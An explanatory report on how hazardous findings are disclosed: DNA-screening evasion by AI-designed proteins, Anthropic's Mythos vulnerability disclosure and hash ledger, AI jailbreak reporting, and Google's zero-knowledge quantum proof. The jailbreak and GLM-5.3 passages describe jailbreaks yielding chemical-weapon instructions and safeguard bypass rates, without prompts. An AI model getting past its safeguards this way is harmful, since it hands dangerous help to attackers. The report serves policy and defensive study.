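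One criterion bears directly on claims that a model lacks an ability. For full marks, a report has to state which scores would indicate that the ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators chose those thresholds before or after running the test. The paper recommends choosing them beforehand but does not require it. A developer that picked the threshold after seeing the score could make nearly any result look reassuring. In one invented example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The evaluators register beforehand that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more testing.

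An assessor gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Developers lose no points for withholding sensitive information if they have shown it to an independent party, note this in the report, and that party provides a statement about it. A report could therefore omit hazardous details and still get full marks. Readers can also infer less from an omission, because they know what kind of information is missing and who has seen it.

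McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. To check that the criteria were clear, they had five people use a late draft of the standard to score two real model reports, then revised the wording. A high score means only that the report is informative. A developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. The standard counts only what is in the report, so a developer gets no points for details published elsewhere.

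The invented study above would fall largely outside STREAM, whose first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. The US standards agency, NIST, may fill that gap. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on uplift studies, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Executive Order 14434 requires federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so there is no final federal guidance yet on what an uplift study should disclose. Its previous draft in this area, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covered benchmarks and was meant for voluntary use.

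### Microsoft's test of DNA screening

The Forum's tiers are a proposal, but a study by Microsoft researchers and others put a similar arrangement into practice. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested the software that DNA manufacturers use to compare each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. They feared that AI design tools could rewrite a harmful protein so thoroughly that the software would no longer recognise it, although the protein might still work.

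Researchers in the Microsoft study used freely available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and ran the variants through four screening programs. The programs recognised nearly all the natural proteins but were much less reliable with the variants, and the weakest program caught only about a quarter of them. After software makers updated the programs, they caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

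The team did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a prediction by other software. The true share of dangerous variants that the updated programs miss could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

The work began in October 2023. The researchers handled the finding much as security experts handle a newly discovered software flaw. According to MIT Technology Review, Microsoft alerted the US government and the makers of the screening software before publishing. The researchers posted a first public account in December 2024, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, after the companies had had time to install the updates.

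### Managed access through IBBIS

The paper publishes the overall design and the detection rates. It leaves out some of the data and code, which could help someone repeat the redesign for harmful purposes. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds that material and decides who may see it.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate researchers with a relevant project. The material is divided into levels by hazard. The lowest contains summaries that pose little risk, a higher one contains sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the software used to produce the variants. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything. IBBIS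 can release material more widely if it becomes less dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the paper's senior author, described this as the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. In the H5N1 case, the journals were willing to consider a similar arrangement, but nobody would run it. This time IBBIS volunteered to hold the material, and a committee judged applicants one by one, so nobody had to draw up a worldwide list of eligible laboratories in advance. Because IBBIS is not a US agency, Americans cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to demand its files.

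The Microsoft case was also easier because most of the people who urgently needed the details were makers of screening software and DNA, a small group that the researchers could contact directly. Several of them were co-authors. With H5N1, the details might have been useful to any health service or veterinary laboratory in a country with infected birds. The IBBIS system mainly serves researchers who want to check or extend a result after the urgent repairs, and it has not had to warn hundreds of laboratories quickly.

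A confidentiality agreement is also weaker protection than a security clearance. IBBIS could refuse further access to someone who leaked the material, and perhaps sue them, but it couldn't retrieve what had leaked. The committee's judgement of each applicant therefore matters more than the contract.

### Reasons to believe the result

Companies that sell DNA or screening software had little to gain from announcing that screening had failed, so their names on the paper make the original weakness easier to believe than if Microsoft alone had reported it. But they did stand to gain from reporting a successful repair, since a detection rate of 97% is good for business. IBBIS, which decides who may check the study, is also not wholly independent of it, because it develops free screening software and one of its staff was a co-author.

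A reader with no access can follow the reasoning and compare the figures. A skilled group could also attempt its own version of the test, because the design tools were freely available. This makes the finding easier to check than most claims about an unreleased AI model, but it also limits how much secrecy can achieve, since anyone who can rebuild the software from the public description doesn't need permission from IBBIS.

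Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the test was too weak and that the updated programs still failed often. He doubted that checking DNA orders could remain the main defence, and preferred to build protections into the AI systems themselves. His objection concerns the defence more than the disclosure, but the case for publishing in October 2025 depended on the updates being good enough, and the people best placed to judge that had helped to make them.

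Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied for access, how many the committee has refused or how long a decision takes. Even totals would help, and they would reveal nothing hazardous. Outsiders would wonder how carefully the committee was checking applicants if it had approved all of them, but if it had approved hardly any, the published result would be almost as hard to verify as if the researchers had kept everything secret.

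## Claude Mythos Preview and coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. The company relied on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and gave details of very few of them.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Anthropic sets out its version of the routine in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The time limits below apply to flaws Anthropic reports before 2027.

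1. A researcher or an AI model finds a possible flaw. Mythos Preview reads a program's code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and writes a report with a demonstration.
2. Somebody else reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to do this.
3. The finder reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainer, with a suggested fix if possible. If the maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator.
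4. An embargo begins. It normally lasts 90 days or, if a fix comes out within that time, until about 45 days after the fix. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.
5. The maintainer releases a fix, and users install it.
6. The finder publishes the details, often under a number in CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws.

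Other finders use slightly different limits. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, allows 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. Since July 2025 it has also announced the affected product and the deadline within a week of each report, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). These announcements let outsiders hold both sides to the deadline but create a small attention hazard by telling attackers which product to examine.

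Coordinated disclosure suits ordinary software flaws because a program's maintainer can usually fix them, so the details need to stay secret only until then. Finders also have a reason to be honest, because anyone with an old copy of the program can reproduce the flaw after publication. Nobody could release a fix for a flu virus, so the H5N1 reviewers had no future date when the methods would be safe to publish.

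### The April announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, lists 11 partners that were offered the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair their systems before other companies built similar models.

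The evidence came in a longer technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It described a few that maintainers had fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model on flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so success did not mean that an attack could take over a real user's computer.

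Partners could use the model, each maintainer received reports about its own software, and the security firms saw the reports they checked. Everyone else received totals, information about a few old flaws, and a list of codes.

At first the partners also had to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. A partner that found a flaw in a shared component could not freely warn a small company that also used it. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic then let partners share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices.

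### What a hash commitment proves

The codes in the April post are hash commitments. A *hash function* H turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing even a comma produces a completely different string. To commit to a message m, the author picks a long random number r, computes

c = H(m, r)

and publishes only c. Later the author publishes m and r, and anyone can recompute c and compare.

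A commitment hides the text because nobody can work backwards from c, and the random number r stops people from guessing. If a developer committed to a whole-number test score between 0% and 100% without using r, an outsider could compute all 101 possible hashes and see which one matches. With a 128-bit r, the outsider would have to try about 10^38 values for each score.

A commitment also prevents the author from substituting a better report later, because it is practically impossible to find a different text with the same hash. For the 224-bit hashes in the April post, finding any two texts with the same hash would take roughly 10^33 attempts.

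Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes, for documents describing flaws or containing working attacks. In May Anthropic added a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes by November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each ledger hash covers a document with fields such as the project, the description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. The listed fields don't include a separate random number. This omission probably doesn't matter for a long technical report, because nobody could guess its exact wording, but it would matter if a developer used the same format for something easier to guess, such as a test score.

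Until the text behind it is released, a hash shows only that some text existed by the date the hash appeared. The text could describe an imaginary flaw, a trivial one, or one that a human found. The files "could be empty", according to a footnote to the April post. Unlike a hash, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret has a particular property. The next section covers Google's zero-knowledge proof of a quantum attack.

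Anthropic (2026) notes on its dashboard that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders should therefore rely only on the date when someone other than Anthropic saved a copy.

Authors can also cheat by committing to many texts and opening only the flattering ones. An analyst who secretly commits to 100 predictions can reveal only the one that came true and appear to have foreseen it. The remedy is to publish every commitment in one place, so readers can count the unopened ones. Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, and it marks findings that it withdraws or recognises as duplicates.

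The 15 April hashes are a weaker case. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. It did not say when it reported each flaw, but the deadline for any reported by 7 April was 20 August at the latest. It does not appear to have added any of the promised documents to the post. One finding since published on the dashboard, in the virtual-machine program Firecracker, resembles an unnamed flaw described in April, but outsiders can't confirm that they are the same without the original document.

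When Anthropic opens an entry in the ledger, it publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. By 2 November the dashboard listed nearly a hundred public CVE records, for programs including Linux, OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice. Readers can check these flaws in the code and the maintainer's fix instead of relying on Anthropic's word.

### The critics and the later evidence

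Ten days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". They asked how often the model had flagged sound code as faulty. Anthropic had said that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that figure doesn't give the rate of false alarms across everything the model produced. A model that raises thousands of false alarms is less useful to both attackers and defenders, because many skilled people are needed to sort through them.

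Schneier and Lie also objected that one company was deciding whose software to protect first. They wanted developers to publish overall performance figures, submit to independent audits and give academic researchers access. The Next Web reported a related complaint from Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, that the model's significance was hard to assess without more hands-on testing.

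On 22 May, Anthropic reported partial data on false alarms in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. More than a quarter were thus real but less serious than the model had estimated. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of every severity and confirmed 94.2%.

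These figures make it very unlikely that most of the flaws claimed in April were false alarms. But they don't describe the model's raw output, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first. Anthropic also chose and hired the firms. The confirmed findings include some flaws that had already been reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

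The model's severity ratings should be treated with similar caution. On its November dashboard, Anthropic reports that they exactly matched the firms' ratings in 88% of cases. That comparison covers only reviewed findings on the ledger, so it probably leaves out many that the firms downgraded and Anthropic never reported. Even in this group, the firms agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 "critical" ratings. They rated most of the others "high".

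The best independent evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that ran its own tests on the model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the same attack. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulated attack, on an industrial network.

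AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of the model, which completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target. The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, but they provide no evidence about how many flaws it had found in real software.

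Anthropic's partners reported results from using Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Like the DNA companies in Microsoft's study, the partners had little to gain from admitting their own weaknesses. But Anthropic selected them, subsidised their use of the model and chose which results to quote.

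Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This is a hard test, because the maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

The research group Epoch AI weighed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in building attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was unsure whether the model was also ahead in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. Earlier models might have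 found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The security company AISLE had meanwhile shown that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This supports the critics' view that a list of impressive discoveries is poor evidence of how much better a new model is. It doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws themselves, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The critics were right that the April evidence was incomplete, but most of the missing evidence that emerged later supported Anthropic.

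### When discovery outruns repair

Anthropic's dashboard also tracks what happened to the flaws after the model found them. The table compares the 22 May version, when Anthropic counted 97 patches, with the 2 November version.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers after validation | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
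| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of patched flaws doubled, the number of unpatched ones tripled. Over those 164 days, the total reported rose by about 21 a day and the total patched by about three. The true number of unpatched flaws may be somewhat lower, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some of the reports that skipped validation are probably false alarms.

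Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Suppose a small project receives 40 valid reports on one day and fixes them one at a time, taking two weeks for each. It will have fixed six when the 90-day embargo ends. Publishing the other 34 would tell attackers about vulnerabilities they could still exploit, but keeping them secret would extend the embargo indefinitely.

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and it says it tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. This reduces the load on volunteers, but the unsent reports wait at Anthropic, where the embargo period hasn't started and the maintainers don't know the flaws exist. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated in June that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace up to then. His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws,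 but anyone can easily repeat the arithmetic from the published totals.

A long queue is more dangerous when other people can find the same flaws. If the chance of someone else finding a given flaw is 2% a month, the chance over three months is about 6%. If better AI models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to about 49%. An embargo would then often fail to keep the flaw from attackers, and users who could protect themselves still wouldn't know about it.

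When Anthropic changed its policy on 16 November, it gave rediscovery as a reason. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the embargo to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic will also wait only 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. The company argues that AI can now help write fixes as well as find flaws. That may be true for a well-staffed project, but a maintainer with 40 reports and no extra help would fix only two before the new deadline for serious flaws. Anthropic says it will keep including a patch or workaround where possible, and will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update.

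Even a prompt patch now offers less protection. A patch shows which code the maintainer changed, and Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could turn a public patch into a working attack without human help, which used to take skilled people days or weeks. Withholding the technical write-up for another month does little to stop an attacker with a similar model, so users need to install patches much faster.

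The company has also missed its own deadlines. In June Garrity counted ten unpublished findings more than 90 days old, and 168 more that would reach that age within a month. Only 27 entries on the ledger were open. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high and critical flaws had passed the deadline without publication, but did not say how many. It gave their maintainers another 30 days, which had not expired in early December. Giving maintainers more time may well be right, but it weakens one of the main reasons to believe an embargoed claim, which is that everyone can check it on a known date.

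Having more people to fix vulnerabilities would help more than any choice of disclosure deadline. In June, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team to handle security reports for critical open-source projects. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes Akrites as a single standard process for coordinated disclosure.

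### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting an AI model past its safeguards, so that it answers questions it should refuse. As with ordinary software flaws, the developer can act on a private report of a jailbreak. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks is much worse than the one for software flaws.

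OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must first be accepted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. The company grades each report against criteria the researcher can't see, and has an incentive to mark it down, since developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack.

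Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers users to report bad answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and that a "thumbs-down" button doesn't let users explain the technique. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

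Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that elicit help with hacking. It set up the channel after the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, reportedly because of such a jailbreak. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel covered only Fable 5 when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August.

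There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because publishing a jailbreak can help attackers even after a "fix" if the developer blocked only one wording and a slight variation still works. A fixed 90-day limit on secrecy is therefore riskier here than with ordinary software. But the danger comes from the prompts and the harmful answers, so it does not justify stopping a researcher from ever saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to respond.

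Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, roughly, that researchers keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at once. Warning other developers matters because some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, and the current agreements do not clearly permit a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company to warn the others. Anthropic once argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers need a process for telling each other about such risks.

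The two authors would eventually like an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected developer. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

### Why a capability has no patch

In April, Anthropic used embargoes for both a set of individual flaws and a model able to find and exploit more of them. Maintainers could repair each flaw, but no repair could eliminate the ability to find and exploit others. Anthropic could restrict its own model and train it to refuse, but it could not control what other developers built.

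Other developers were already close to matching Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. When others independently discover a software flaw, that is a reason to press the maintainer for a faster fix. But each developer that reaches a capability makes its own decision about releasing it, and the least cautious one largely determines what attackers can get.

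The risk is greatest with *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot withdraw a copy, monitor its use or force its owner to install better safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this gap didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's sudden jump.

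That took about five months, by Anthropic's account. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported on 29 September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Zhipu, so their findings call for some caution, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

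Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, although finding a flaw protects users only after the maintainer has fixed it and they have installed the fix. By October, Anthropic was replacing the project's single group of partners with three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply for the level that suited their work. By then, both attackers and researchers without an invitation could download GLM-5.3 and test a model of this kind.

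## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a quantum attack

The hashes that Anthropic published in April 2026 could not prove that its secret documents described real flaws. A *zero-knowledge proof* can do more, because it proves that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In March 2026, Google used one to announce a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break widely used cryptography. The result did not concern AI capabilities, but it was a full trial of proving a hazardous result without disclosing it. Within about two months, outsiders had forged the proof and reconstructed the attack Google had kept secret.

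### What Google withheld

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, web traffic and software updates. Each user has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key computed from it. Nobody knows how to find the private key from the public key in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, but none exists yet.

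How soon a quantum computer capable of the attack might exist depends partly on how much computation the attack needs. Researchers measure this by counting *logical qubits*, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine the running time. A *quantum circuit* is the list of operations the computer would carry out. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two new circuits in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

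They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit, a nearly 20-fold reduction from earlier estimates. If the machine did half the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after seeing the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment in transit.

The team published these totals to show how urgent it is to switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It withheld the circuits and compared this to an embargo on a software flaw. But some of the systems at risk cannot be fixed. More than 1.7 million bitcoin sit in an old, vulnerable format, and nobody can move coins whose owners have lost their keys. The secrecy therefore had no natural end date, as with the H5N1 papers.

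Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, had meant to publish it in full, as the team had done with earlier attacks, but he recalls "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He thought there was between a 10% and a 50% chance that a quantum computer able to run such attacks would exist within years. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography by then. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and Gidney was easy to persuade, partly because he had always wanted to publish one. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that Drake, apparently the co-author Justin Drake, blamed the delay on censorship-related pressure.

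Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google also "engaged with the U.S. government" before the announcement. They do not say whether officials saw the circuits.

### How the proof works

The security company Trail of Bits gives a simple example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A public program adds two secret numbers. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

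Google's secret input was a quantum circuit, and its public program was a test of that circuit.

1. Google publishes a hash of the circuit, which commits it to one particular file.
2. It also publishes the checking program, so that anyone can read what the test involves.
3. The program uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 test inputs.
4. It simulates the circuit on every input and compares the results with the right answers. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit uses only a restricted set of operations.
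5. It counts the qubits and gates. If the circuit passes every test and stays within the stated limits, the program outputs the limits and the hash.
6. Software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine turns the record of this run into a short proof that the program really did produce that output from some secret input.

The virtual machine behaves like a simple processor and records its state after every instruction. Each state must follow from the previous one by fixed rules. The software encodes this very long record so that a single false step would cause errors throughout the encoded version, and a few random checks would almost certainly detect them. A final cryptographic layer shrinks the proof to a few hundred bytes and hides the circuit. That layer relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind the paper warns about could forge the proof.

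The circuits perform only one part of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. This part takes the most computation, and the attack repeats it many times. The proof covers one circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

A reader can work out the cost of the whole attack from these figures. Finding a 256-bit key takes 2 × 256 = 512 additions. Standard techniques combine them in groups of 16, which leaves 32, and then save four more, which leaves 28. Each of the 28 also needs 3 × 2^16 gates, or about 197,000, to look up precomputed values. For the second circuit, the total is

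28 × (2,100,000 + 197,000) ≈ 64 million Toffoli gates,

which is within the announced limit of 70 million.

The cryptography firm Symbolic Software points out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that this calculation is ordinary published reasoning and not part of the proof. The proof also does not cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes engineers can keep error rates low in far larger machines than they have built so far.

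### What 9,024 tests can show

There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the program tests a sample. Suppose the circuit gives a wrong answer on 0.1% of inputs. It passes one random test with probability 0.999, and all of them with probability

0.999^9024 ≈ 0.00012,

or about 0.01%. If it is wrong on 1% of inputs, the probability falls to about 2^-130, which is effectively zero. But a circuit that is wrong on only 0.01% of inputs would pass 41% of the time, so the test cannot rule out rare errors.

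Rare errors hardly matter to an attacker. If each of the 28 additions independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, the attack would still succeed about three times in four, and the attacker could run it again. Symbolic Software wanted a formal analysis of how errors in one addition affect the whole attack, but the paper doesn't include one.

The sampling argument works only if the prover cannot choose the inputs. Otherwise, Google could have picked 9,024 inputs that its circuit handled correctly. Deriving the inputs from the circuit with a hash function prevents this, because any change to the circuit produces a new and unpredictable set.

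A dishonest prover could still cheat by making trivial changes to a faulty circuit and privately repeating the test until a version passed. If the circuit were wrong on 0.1% of inputs, this would take about 8,300 attempts on average, which is well within reach of a large company. If it were wrong on 1%, it would take about 2^130 attempts, which is infeasible. Babbush and colleagues therefore claim only that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs.

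### The forged proof

In mid-April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that passed Google's own verification. Keegan Ryan had made it by exploiting bugs in the checking program, not by discovering a better quantum method. The proof was for a circuit that supposedly needed only 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten both of Google's circuits on every measure.

One bug was that the program did not check whether every operation in the circuit file was of a recognised type. Ryan gave his Toffoli gates invalid codes, so the program ran them without counting them. The true count was nearly six million. Another bug allowed the same qubit to be both the input and the output of an operation, so the circuit could erase information. Operations on a quantum computer have to be reversible, so no quantum computer could have run Ryan's circuit.

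The cryptography had worked, and the forged proof correctly showed that Google's program had accepted a secret input that it should have rejected. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge systems shift readers' trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. A claim of zero gates would have made any specialist suspicious, but Ryan could have forged a believable number just as easily.

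Google fixed the program and the proof, and thanked Ryan in a revised paper dated 17 April. The published circuit hashes also changed, because the team had started hashing the circuit files directly. The team says the circuits themselves are unchanged. Outsiders can check each proof against its own hash, but they can't tell from the two hashes alone whether the circuits are the same.

Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with clear instructions. If Google had kept the program secret, the proof would have been almost worthless, since nobody would have known what test the circuit had passed. Writing a good checking program also takes expertise in the subject. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) notes that a circuit that gives correct answers may still fail inside a larger quantum computation, because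 it must also clear its temporary memory without leaving traces that disturb the rest of the computation.

### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives the full design and the code.

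| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million in fact | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |

Schrottenloher tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs but did not simulate every gate, so Google's test was stricter in that respect. But other researchers can inspect, correct and adapt Schrottenloher's design, which they cannot do with Google's.

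Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained why the secret had been easy to uncover. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of the circuit, and the team had already published a more compact way to multiply in a paper about a different algorithm. Schrottenloher had read the team's papers and realised that the method applied here. Gidney's colleagues had not expected the secret to last the year. Some outsiders had also guessed that it contained little new. The cryptographer Marcel Tiepelt found the numbers "not so surprising" in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), an April discussion on a NIST mailing list, and thought Google had probably used optimisations similar to published ones.

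Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly, and gives three reasons why such secrets will not last. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, which makes a large difference in a field as small as quantum computing. Just knowing that a solution exists can help someone find it. Criminals or hostile governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. The first two reasons correspond to Bostrom's attention hazard and idea hazard, and a zero-knowledge proof strengthens both by removing any doubt that the solution is real.

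Withholding the circuits seems to have achieved very little. It kept them from the public for about two months, when nobody had a machine that could run them. Google's deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029, so defenders needed years, and a two-month delay gave them almost no advantage. Withholding the circuits would have been more useful if the idea behind them had been hard to rediscover and an attacker could have used it immediately, but neither was true.

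The proof made the warning more credible. Symbolic Software called the evidence strong but inconclusive, yet it advised all its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, largely because of Google's result. It also objected that secrecy left other researchers able only to verify a claim Google had chosen, when they could otherwise have looked for mistakes anywhere in the work. Full publication would have given the same warning and allowed an audit.

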